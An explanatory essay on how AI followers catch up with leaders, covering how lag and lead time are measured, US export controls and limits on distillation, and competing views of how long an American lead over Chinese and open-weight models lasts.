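# How followers catch up, and how much lead time AI restrictions buy

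## Lead time, lag and the restrictions meant to lengthen it

When one developer of artificial intelligence (AI) first reaches a new capability, others usually reach it months or years later. That interval matters a good deal if the capability is dangerous, because until others catch up, one company or country decides what to do with the capability, and everyone else has time to prepare for its spread. Governments and AI companies have adopted several measures to lengthen the interval, and they disagree about how much time the measures gain.

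In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI system that in its judgement could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It kept the system off general sale and gave it to roughly 50 organisations, which used it to search their own code for flaws. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have systems of the same class within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, issued a rule to stop companies from China and other restricted countries from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad, which it presented as a way round its existing controls (BIS, 2026). If the rule works, Chinese developers, who are among the likely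 followers, will take longer to catch up than they otherwise would.

### Models, training and compute

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. Developers train a model by running large amounts of text or other data through it while a procedure gradually adjusts the parameters to improve the results. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) distinguishes two stages of training in its account of the November rule ("SI", for super intelligence, is American officials' current term for AI). Pretraining builds the model's basic capabilities and takes a great deal of processing power. Post-training then refines how the model performs particular tasks.

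Compute is the processing power that developers use to build, train and run models. It comes from specialised chips, chiefly those of the American company Nvidia. A data centre for training a leading model may hold hundreds of thousands of these chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two steps in turning money into capability. Hardware prices determine how much compute a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency determines how much capability that compute yields. Algorithmic efficiency rises as researchers find better methods and data.

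Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Each benchmark covers only a narrow field, and developers choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, but the blogger scaling01 (2026) pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that none of them tested skill in cyberattack or biology. A developer can catch up in programming and still trail in mathematics, so any claim that one developer is behind another has to specify the skill being compared.

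Some developers keep a model's parameters on their own computers and let customers use it over the internet, so they can refuse a request or withdraw access. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters and run them, and the developer cannot take them back. Users can also remove the developer's safeguards, a point that Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes about Chinese releases in particular.

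### Lag and lead time bought

The leader is the developer or country that first reaches a capability. A follower is any that reaches it later, and the lag is the time between the two arrivals. The lead time a restriction buys is how much later the follower arrives than it would have without the restriction.

Suppose the leader reaches some capability on 1 January 2027. A follower, left alone, would get there on 1 August, in month 7. A restriction holds it up until 1 November, month 10. The lag is then ten months, but the restriction bought three. In symbols, with L for the leader's date and F₀ and F₁ for the follower's dates without and with the restriction:

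lag = F₁ − L  
lead time bought = F₁ − F₀

The full ten-month lead matters to a hospital that has to repair its software before attackers get the capability. But the follower would have been seven months behind without the restriction, so only the other three months count towards whether it was worth its downsides.

Only one of the follower's two release dates, with the restriction or without it, ever happens. The Chinese developer Zhipu planned to release its model GLM-5.5 in November 2026. According to VOA, which cites Reuters, the model was behind schedule by the end of that month, and one source said that the new American restrictions could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Some of the delay probably has other causes, because the rule took effect only on 19 November, when a model due that month should have been most of the way through training. Some data centres that already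 served Chinese customers also had until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission. We can therefore only guess at F₀, the date on which Zhipu would have released the model without the rule.

A restriction can also add different amounts of lead time for different capabilities. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release brought the same improvement and the interval exactly doubled, the next three models would come 6, 12 and 18 months late. But a company that cannot rent foreign chips has a strong reason to make domestic ones work. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, told VOA that he expects the gap to widen in the near term, but that the shift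 to domestic hardware could make China's industry less vulnerable to such restrictions over time. For capabilities that are still many years off, a restriction could add no lead time, or even reduce it.

Defining lag requires choosing which follower to track and which dates to compare. A rival company with a large budget may need months to catch up where an individual with a few chips needs years, and for some dangers the individual's lag is the one that matters. The choice of dates matters because a model may be in use before its release. Anthropic's employees, for example, had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. If leaders hold finished models back for longer than followers do, comparing release dates understates the lag, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues for the United States and China.

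### A lead on one capability and a lead in general

Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 12 months was about a fixed target, the ability of one model in the spring of 2026. Less than three weeks earlier, in its paper *2028*, the company had urged American policymakers to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China "in frontier capabilities", meaning whatever the best models can do at the time. People call both a "lead", but the two behave quite differently.

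A developer's lead on a fixed capability ends permanently when the follower reaches that capability, however far the leader has advanced by then. The running gap between two developers who both keep advancing can stay constant for years, widen or close. Suppose the leader reaches capability X in January 2027 and a harder capability Y in January 2028, and the follower reaches them in August 2027 and August 2028. The running gap is seven months throughout, but the lead on X ends in August 2027. If X is the ability to design a pathogen, the leader's later progress to Y may do little to reduce the risk from the follower having X.

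A model by Pilz and colleagues shows how both can be true at once. It imagines a large developer, a medium-sized one and an individual, each with a fixed budget, and efficiency improves equally for all three. The large developer reaches "Capability X" first, followed by the medium-sized one and eventually the individual. By then, the same improvements have taken the large developer well beyond X. In practice, the biggest companies have also raised their spending fastest and kept some of their methods secret, which widens the gap at any given time. A ceiling on useful performance narrows it. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader has hardly any room to do better.

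Which of the two matters depends on the danger. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner separates "frontier targets" from "fixed-capability targets" and puts terrorism using AI in the second group. She argues that chip export controls are useless for stopping someone who stacks eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many players can build the largest data centres. She regards the time before a dangerous capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer" for building better defences, and rejects the hope of preventing the spread indefinitely.

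Toner grants that the running gap will also protect against misuse in some cases, because whoever has the stronger model can use it to defend against the weaker one. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this works in biology, where even a very capable model of proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model helped to design. Software looks more favourable to the defender, but fixing flaws still takes calendar time, which a better model only partly shortens. The first partners to use Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months, and Anthropic reported that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching them.

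The running gap is the natural measure for rivalry between states, and some people treat it as a limit on how much the leader can slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for pacing, the deliberate slowing of the most advanced AI development, but holds that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and no one seemed to have a clear answer.

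### Looking backward and looking forward

A running gap in months can be backward-looking, meaning how long ago the leader was where the follower is today, or forward-looking, meaning how long the follower will take to reach where the leader is today. Most published figures are backward-looking because the forward-looking gap is a forecast.

The backward-looking and forward-looking gaps are equal only if both sides move at the same speed. If the leader scores 100 and gains 15 points a year, while the follower scores 90 and gains 10, then the leader passed 90 eight months ago (10 ÷ 15 of a year) and the follower will reach 100 in twelve months (10 ÷ 10 of a year). If the follower moved faster than the leader, the forward-looking gap would be the shorter one. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated China's backward-looking gap at about 6 months and its forward-looking gap at about 11. The 11 months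 are counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April, and the projected wait from July was under eight months.

The forward-looking gap on the day the leader reaches a capability is a forecast of the lag on that capability, and the backward-looking gap on the day the follower reaches it is the lag itself. A new restriction therefore takes time to affect the backward-looking gap. If a rule denies the follower chips for its next training run, the gap does not change that day. The effect appears only later, as the leader moves on and the follower's next model does not arrive.

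### The restrictions

Five kinds of restriction are at issue:

- Chip export controls bar the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China; as The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* recounts, the United States introduced them in 2022 and tightened them a year later to stop Chinese companies from ordering through overseas affiliates.
- Limits on renting compute extend those controls to data centres in third countries: under the November 2026 rule, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence for chips that it knows will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of compute to a company with headquarters in China or another listed country.
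- Withheld or staged release keeps a model from the public or admits a few users first, as with Anthropic's later Mythos models, which, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states, only vetted organisations can use.
- Blocks on distillation make it harder to collect a model's outputs and train another model on them; American companies now hide their models' full reasoning and run programs that flag attempts at extraction.
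- Secrecy and security keep methods and parameters inside the company: OpenAI described the design and data of its GPT-2 model in 2019 and published almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023.

The two hardware restrictions raise the compute ratio, which is the leader's available compute divided by the follower's. The other three are meant to stop the leader's work from helping anyone else.

### How followers gain

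Followers gain in five main ways, and the easiest is proof of feasibility. Once a leader has shown that something can be done, followers know that it is possible and roughly which direction to take. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, but announcing it gave every rival this information. Published methods spare followers experiments that the leader has already run. Distillation lets them train their models on a stronger model's answers. Researchers who change employers bring unpublished methods and tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain from practice and that documents don't capture. Pilz and colleagues thought in 2023 that efficiency gains were spreading mainly through such moves, because the leading companies had stopped publishing. Finally, the compute needed to reach a given capability gets cheaper, because chips improve and more efficient algorithms need less of it.

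ChinaTalk uses the cycling term "drafting" for everything a follower gains from working close behind a leader. A cyclist riding in another's slipstream keeps pace with far less effort. Distillation is one form of drafting. Another is waiting a few months to buy the same training data the leader bought new, at a fraction of the price. The term doesn't cover cheaper chips, because hardware prices would drop even without a leader to follow, and secrecy at the leading companies won't stop that.

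The lag ends at once if the follower steals the parameters of the leader's model or the leader publishes them, because the follower then doesn't need to train its own model.

The restrictions also affect different stages of a follower's work, so they add lead time on different models and at different dates. Chan expects blocks on distillation to hurt some Chinese developers sooner, because they affect post-training and so the smaller releases between flagships. Limits on remote compute would mainly affect the large pretraining runs that produce the flagships.

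## Four views of how long a lead lasts

People who disagree about these restrictions usually disagree first about why followers are only months behind. Some think that any lead will soon disappear, whatever governments do, and that the time is best spent preparing. Others think that the United States has enough of an advantage in compute to keep a long lead if it stops chips and model outputs from leaking to China. A smaller group attributes much of the followers' speed to the leader, and critics of export controls think that the controls have made China faster. The camps overlap, and Lennart Heim, a compute policy researcher, helped write an early statement of the case for preparing but also defends chip controls.

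### The lead will run out, so use it to prepare

Governments can try to control which AI systems companies build and who gets them. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues pointed out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that this gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. They proposed also assuming that a capability will spread to some extent, and reducing the harm it does when it spreads.

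In 2025 the policy researcher Helen Toner responded to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, locking down model parameters and building safeguards into the models. She agrees with them that AI could make terrorist attacks much easier and that a single one could be catastrophic. But she argues that the cost of matching a given capability falls so fast that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. She compares this to an imaginary world in which a small nuclear weapon takes less uranium every year, so controls become more intrusive and less effective. At first inspectors would only have to watch the enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil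 contains traces of uranium.

Toner's "adaptation buffer" differs slightly from the lag. It starts once people can clearly see a capability coming, which may be before any developer has it, and ends when the capability becomes widely available. When she wrote, she thought the buffer had already started for models that help a novice make a known pathogen, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to doing so. Companies and governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying its end, for instance by keeping the newest models private for some time before anyone releases an open equivalent. Toner supports limited use of this approach. Researchers can also give defenders more time, without slowing any follower, by improving forecasts so that the buffer starts earlier. For example, they can run trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps towards a bioweapon.

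She would use the time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, develop vaccines that work against many pathogens, stockpile protective equipment and help the operators of power grids and other critical systems prepare. She admits this might not be enough. A new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, and she would not be optimistic if several new dangers arrived within a few years. She also limits the argument to misuse by people, because humanity has never had to adapt to machines more capable than itself.

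Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more hostile to restrictions because they think restrictions do damage of their own. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that states can easily afford to train them. As training gets cheaper, a government that wanted to police it would have to watch more and more data centres. Restrictions would also leave the market to a few companies, and if thousands of applications run on the same model, one flaw exposes all of them, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A country that has relied on keeping a model secret is in trouble if someone leaks the parameters. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, through measures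 such as early-warning systems and incentives for software developers to use AI in defence. They also cautiously recommend open model releases, so that defenders everywhere have good models.

They returned to the subject in May 2026 to answer the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought that AI's dangers justified extraordinary government action. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they wrote that publicly available models were by then at most a few months behind the best ones. (Toner's couple of years is longer because she is counting the time until someone with a laptop can catch up.) They think a few months are worth having. They accept well-run voluntary testing before release as a way to give defenders time, and they call chip export controls a modest measure on which reasonable people can differ. But they oppose making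 restriction the main defence. To keep restriction working, they argue, a government would have to control open-weight releases and then online access to capable models, and they ask whether supporters would also restrict the movement of researchers. If a breakthrough then made training much cheaper, the country would be unprepared. They concede that resilience needs legislation, money and agencies that work together, and that the American government has been bad at all of these.

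A short lead also changes what a country should be willing to give up for it. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, attacks what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that a country should drop safety rules in order to outrun its rivals. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, says that the idea depends on three assumptions:

- a burst of speed produces a lead that rivals can't quickly erase (the "durable lead assumption");
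- safety rules slow developers enough to matter in the race;
- arriving first adds more to a country's security than the hurried, lightly governed systems take away.

Abiri argues against a lasting lead by citing a public ranking in which users vote on models' answers. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times China's AI compute at the time and attracted nearly twelve times as much private AI investment in 2024. Abiri attributes the convergence to falling costs, open publication and researchers changing jobs. He grants that a year's superiority could be worth a sacrifice if it delivered something decisive, such as secure infrastructure or a breakthrough in defence. But he doesn't expect it to, and concludes that countries should keep and strengthen their safety rules.

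### Compute can hold the lead

*2028*, which Anthropic published on 14 May 2026, also puts Chinese models only months behind, but it gives a different reason. Chinese developers have excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but too few chips and too little money. In Anthropic's view, they keep up by smuggling American chips or renting them abroad, and by distilling American models. If the United States and its allies cut off both the chip access and the distillation, Anthropic thinks they may be able to lock in the lead of 12 to 24 months that it wants.

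Anthropic expects such a lead to last because an advantage in compute compounds. Researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so the developer with more chips finds more improvements, and each improvement lets it do more with those chips. This cycle should speed up as AI models do more of the research themselves. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers' inventiveness, which some people expect scarcity to increase, has not so far made up for their shortage of chips. It also doesn't expect Chinese hardware to fill the gap soon, citing an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives the same percentages and describes the assumptions behind them as very aggressive in Huawei's favour, starting from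 twice the highest public estimate of the company's 2025 output.

The paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, policymakers have tightened the controls and disrupted distillation. American models have that lead and it is growing, so when an American company releases a model that is as big a step forward as Mythos Preview was, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to set rules for AI and secure their computer systems, and the size of the lead gives Washington leverage in negotiations with Beijing.

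In the other version, policymakers have left the gaps open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are a few months behind, but the state deploys them faster in the economy and the military. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate AI to much of the world from data centres full of older chips. China can spare those chips because its own companies are using American ones. Democracies get no security advantage from having developed the technology first.

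To reach the better outcome, Anthropic wants more money for enforcement, tighter rules on foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment, a law stating that distillation attacks are illegal, and government support for exports of American AI. It also says a comfortable lead would help safety, because companies in a close race are under pressure to skip precautions. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers for customers, so it would also gain commercially from these measures.

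*Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, reaches a similar conclusion with more arithmetic. It puts the United States' share of the world's advanced AI chips at about 75% and China's at about 15%. Yet in the group's scenario China trails by only three to six months through 2028, because the American chips are scattered among many companies while China gathers 10% of the world's total into one national project. The leading American company has 15 to 20%, so it has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as China's project, although the United States has 5 times as much as China.

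The group doesn't think China could make up the difference with talent or secret methods, because methods leak too easily for either side to stay far ahead and researchers need compute to test their ideas. In its model of AI research, a thousandfold increase in the number of top researchers speeds up progress only 25 times, so having two to four times as many would make little difference. It therefore expects enforcing the chip controls to help a great deal. With weak enforcement, it expects a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030, while strict enforcement would let a strong lead last until 2035 or beyond. It estimates that strict enforcement would cost a few hundred million dollars. The group would prefer an international agreement to a race. It also says slower AI progress would favour China, which may be making large numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s.

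Heim expects the controls to do less to hold back any single model. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he predicted that China would probably match American models that year. He compares compute to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make it in volume or try out many others. Similarly, a country with a tenth of the compute can train one competitive model, but it can't run that model for as many users or support as many developers. He therefore thinks the United States can keep a lead in the use of AI across the economy. He wants it to enforce its controls faster and use its compute, and he thinks it's a mistake to focus on preventing "temporary model parity". But he added that the controls might hurt Chinese models more as training runs grew, since matching a cluster of 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips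 could take 300,000 of Huawei's best chips.

The November 2026 rule on rented compute follows this reasoning. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, rented chips make up about a third of the compute available to Chinese developers for training their most advanced models. The article estimates how many months the rule delays China's supply of compute, but cautions that the gap in model capabilities is probably narrower than the gap in compute, partly because followers can copy.

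### The follower depends on the leader

ChinaTalk's December 2026 article on an American slowdown estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't copy American developers. If that is right, copying erases about half of the lead that America's compute should give it. Part of China's speed would then depend on American progress, and China would have less to copy if American developers slowed down.

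Suppose a Chinese developer matches each American model seven months after its release, mainly by learning from it. The American company then holds its next model back for an extra six months of safety testing. If the Chinese developer can't start learning from the model until its release, it also finishes six months later. The gap between the two releases is still seven months, but the true gap, counted from the day the American company first had the model, has grown from seven months to thirteen. Real followers also make progress on their own, so the delay would set them back by less than six months. ChinaTalk expects that release delays would probably sustain the true gap and might even widen it.

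The article separately considers direct limits on American developers, such as a cap on their compute or on their use of AI to automate research. It predicts that these would take away a good part of the United States' lead but would not put China ahead. Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last, so a large cut in compute reduces progress less than one might expect. For example, if each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before, a developer that gives up half its compute falls back by only about three-tenths of a step. From all this, ChinaTalk concludes that the case for the United States regulating without waiting for an agreement with China is stronger than most people assume.

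ChinaTalk isn't convinced that better use of chips explains how close Chinese developers are to American ones. It cites Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI, who sees little reason to expect developers with few chips to find better algorithms faster than developers who can run many more experiments. China has produced some important efficiency improvements, but those spread to American companies too.

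80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript from December 2026, makes much the same case to a general audience. It challenges a statement by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". It argues that China couldn't keep up without American help, including American chips. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they have much less money to replace that help.

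Anthropic also supplies some evidence for this view, although it wants controls to slow China first. It cites a former ByteDance researcher who described distillation as a shortcut that lets Chinese developers avoid investing in their own data pipelines. A company that skips this investment can follow quickly, but it would presumably struggle without a leader to follow.

### Restrictions make the follower faster

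On 12 June 2026 the American government applied export controls to an AI model for the first time. It ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The next day Zhipu released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised it as access without borders. The government later reversed its decision on Fable 5.

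Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that the new export controls repeated the failure of the chip controls. Three years of tightening limits on chips had not produced a lasting gap between American and Chinese AI, and by their account the gap had narrowed. They suspect that the limits themselves helped narrow it faster, because China had to build cheaper AI that didn't depend on American suppliers, and then gave it away. Every sudden restriction also gives foreign customers a reason to find a supplier that Washington can't cut off. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of the traffic in late 2024 and a majority in 2026. Singapore has built its national model on Alibaba's Qwen.

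Graylin and Rosenwasser also object to banning foreigners from using a model on the grounds that foreigners help build it, since up to 70% of technical staff at the leading American companies were born abroad. They grant that the government had a reason to act, because a model with strong hacking skills could greatly help an attacker if its safeguards failed. But they want American models kept open to the world and regulated at home. They point out that China has for years required a security assessment before any public launch, and that more than 700 models had gone through the process by the end of 2025.

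Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, makes a related argument about chips. According to the Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), he argues that tighter controls would only lead China to make its own chips sooner, and the United States would lose the chance to keep China dependent on American compute. On this view, selling the chips preserves some leverage over China. Huang has a financial interest in these sales. Abiri cites a forecast that one tightening of the controls in 2025 would cost Nvidia $8 billion of sales in a single quarter. Huang stepped down in November 2026 during a scandal over chips diverted to China, but according to ChinaTalk the board has since reinstated him under pressure from President Trump.

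In Rhodium's projections, the effect of strict controls depends heavily on whether he is right about China's response. If Washington lets Chinese companies rent compute from American providers, the US-to-China compute ratio in 2030 is 5 with slow growth in China's chip industry and 3 with fast growth. With strict enforcement, the ratio is 17 with slow growth and 5 with fast growth. So if strict controls caused the industry to grow fast when it would otherwise have grown slowly, both policies would lead to a ratio of 5.

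### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about what a lead is for, which no measurement will settle, but much of it is about facts. Abiri thinks the lag has been shrinking, as do Graylin and Rosenwasser. Nearly two years after the Chinese company DeepSeek convinced many people that China had caught up, 80,000 Hours puts the lag at about six months. They may partly be measuring different things. Abiri measures the gap in percentage points on rankings and tests, and that gap can shrink as both sides near a test's maximum score, even if the number of months between them stays the same.

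How fast costs fall matters most to the arguments of Toner, Narayanan and Kapoor. Abiri reports that matching GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, cost $4.6 million that year and $450,000 two years later. If dangerous capabilities get cheaper much more slowly than that, controls on access will work for longer than Toner expects.

DeepSeek is also at the centre of the dispute over copying and efficiency. Abiri uses it to argue that ingenuity can overcome a shortage of hardware. He compares its reported training cost of $6 million with its American competitors' roughly $100 million, though he adds that the total development cost was probably much higher. The AI Futures Project cites a later estimate of about $1.6 billion and says that DeepSeek bought a large number of chips just before the controls took effect. If distillation and the rest of drafting are worth only a month or two, ChinaTalk's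 case for a unilateral slowdown is much weaker, and almost all of Anthropic's 12 to 24 months would have to come from chips.

Few of these writers think that know-how stays within the company that developed it. The AI Futures Project says companies learn from each other through papers, job moves and even talking to each other's models, which would leave little for secrecy to protect. It also expects both governments to tighten security considerably, but doubts they can go very far before researchers start to quit.

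People also draw on different historical precedents. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that nuclear controls were partly enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, but they see no such bottleneck in AI. They think encryption software is a better precedent, which the American government tried to keep from spreading in the 1990s before it gave up. Supporters of chip controls believe AI does have a bottleneck, since a single company in the Netherlands makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. On whether the controls pushed China to make its own chips, Anthropic notes that Beijing had launched its main programmes for chip self-sufficiency years earlier.

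Finally, the lag may change when the leader changes pace. If China's speed doesn't depend on America's, each month of American delay shortens the lead by a month, and it makes sense for Anthropic to want China slowed first. If China advances partly by following American work, an American delay slows China too, and the lead shrinks by less. The effect of a delay could also change over time. Rhodium Group considers the most important question to be whether AI systems that build their own successors would give the front-runner a decisive lead or only speed up progress gradually. If the lead were decisive, a follower six months behind when those systems arrived might never catch up.

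## How far behind followers are, and whether the lag is shrinking

Estimates made in 2026 put Chinese or open-weight models about one to ten months behind the best American ones. Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests and the method for converting scores into time.

Some researchers compare Chinese models with American ones, while others compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose parameters the developer keeps private. The two comparisons overlap heavily because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. They overlapped less in 2024, when the American company Meta made some of the best open-weight models.

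### From scores to months

Researchers measure a backward-looking gap by finding the date when the leader had the follower's score, but the scores rarely match exactly because each release jumps past the one before. For example, if the leader releases a model that scores 50 in January and another that scores 60 in April, a follower that releases a model scoring 57 in September is eight months behind counting from the first model and five counting from the second. scaling01 reports both numbers for Chinese models, then fits a trend line to each country's best models and measures the distance between the lines in months. One unusually good release has less effect on a trend line, but for the same reason the line is slow to show a real change of pace.

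The gap also depends on when it is measured. It shrinks when the follower releases a better model, then grows by a month every month until the next release. Measuring it on the day of a follower's release therefore gives the smallest gap, which is shorter than the average over all days.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI builds it with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. Each model gets a single number for its capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, a, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. In the usual form of such a model, the predicted score is

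score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A program then searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the actual scores at once. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, and nobody has to decide by hand how much each benchmark counts, although the choice of benchmarks still matters. GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 126 on the index, GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150, and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) scores 158.

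The formula also shows why gaps in percentage scores mislead. With a slope of 0.1, two models 10 points apart in capability score 50% and 73% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the weaker model's capability, but 95% and 98% on a benchmark 30 points easier. The 3% gap that China Daily reports between Chinese and American models is a difference in score, so it could correspond to a lag of a few weeks or most of a year.

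ECI points are easier to convert into time, because you can divide them by the leader's yearly gain. By scaling01's estimate, OpenAI has been gaining 14.3 points a year, so 8 points take almost seven months. But leaders don't improve steadily. Claude 3 Opus, one of the best models of March 2024, scored 127 in data from Epoch AI, only a point more than GPT-4 a year earlier. A follower at 124 that month was a year behind, but three more points would have brought it almost level with the leader.

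### The main measurements

For each day since 2023, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model and finds the last date when the leading American model was no more than one point better. The time since that date is the lag, which averages 7 months and ranges from 4 to 14. It was longest in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI released that April.

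The figure for late 2025 is sensitive to small revisions in the scores. In the scores behind that analysis, the best Chinese models were about 1.5 points short of o3, which put them seven and a half months behind on 1 December. But Epoch AI re-estimates every score as new results arrive, and in its May 2026 data, DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December, is only 0.8 points short of o3. That is within the one-point margin, so the same rule would count China as level with the American leader of early August, just before GPT-5 came out, and put it less than four months behind on 1 December.

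Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of 3.5 months between January 2023 and October 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap sometimes disappeared, as when Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for several weeks in 2024.

From January to May 2026, open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index, according to Epoch. Four months seems short for 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released eight and a half months apart. The lag is short because Epoch uses a lenient rule for catching up. It recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as level with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the runs. When Epoch requires the open model's score to be strictly higher, the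 average lag is six months.

Lags are longer on narrower tests. An October 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on a version of the index for hacking skills. In September, the lag was about seven months on a test of understanding photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, a task developers are less likely to have trained their models for.

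Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, measured the lag in hacking alone in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It used two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. On these, GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. The second is a set of simulated networks that a model has to break into on its own. One attack has 32 steps, and the institute thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

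The institute concludes that open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. But DeepSeek's V4 Pro lagged by more than seven months on the 32-step attack, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best models at hacking in its time. The institute gives the network results less weight because it has only a few networks, and because a model may fail at long-term planning rather than at hacking.

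The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested the same DeepSeek model in April on nine benchmarks in five fields. It uses a simpler version of item response theory, without separate slopes, and fits it to individual questions. It found DeepSeek V4 about as capable as GPT-5 and therefore about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own report had put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The scores on five of the benchmarks suggest why the two accounts differ:

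| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek V4 is one percentage point behind Opus 4.6 on the science questions, which are public. It is 16 or 17 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, and on ARC-AGI-2, where outsiders have only limited access to the questions. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it can't have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

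*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the years since 2022 into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measures how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each era. In the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, it took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer), Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months. The paper concludes that the time halves with each era.

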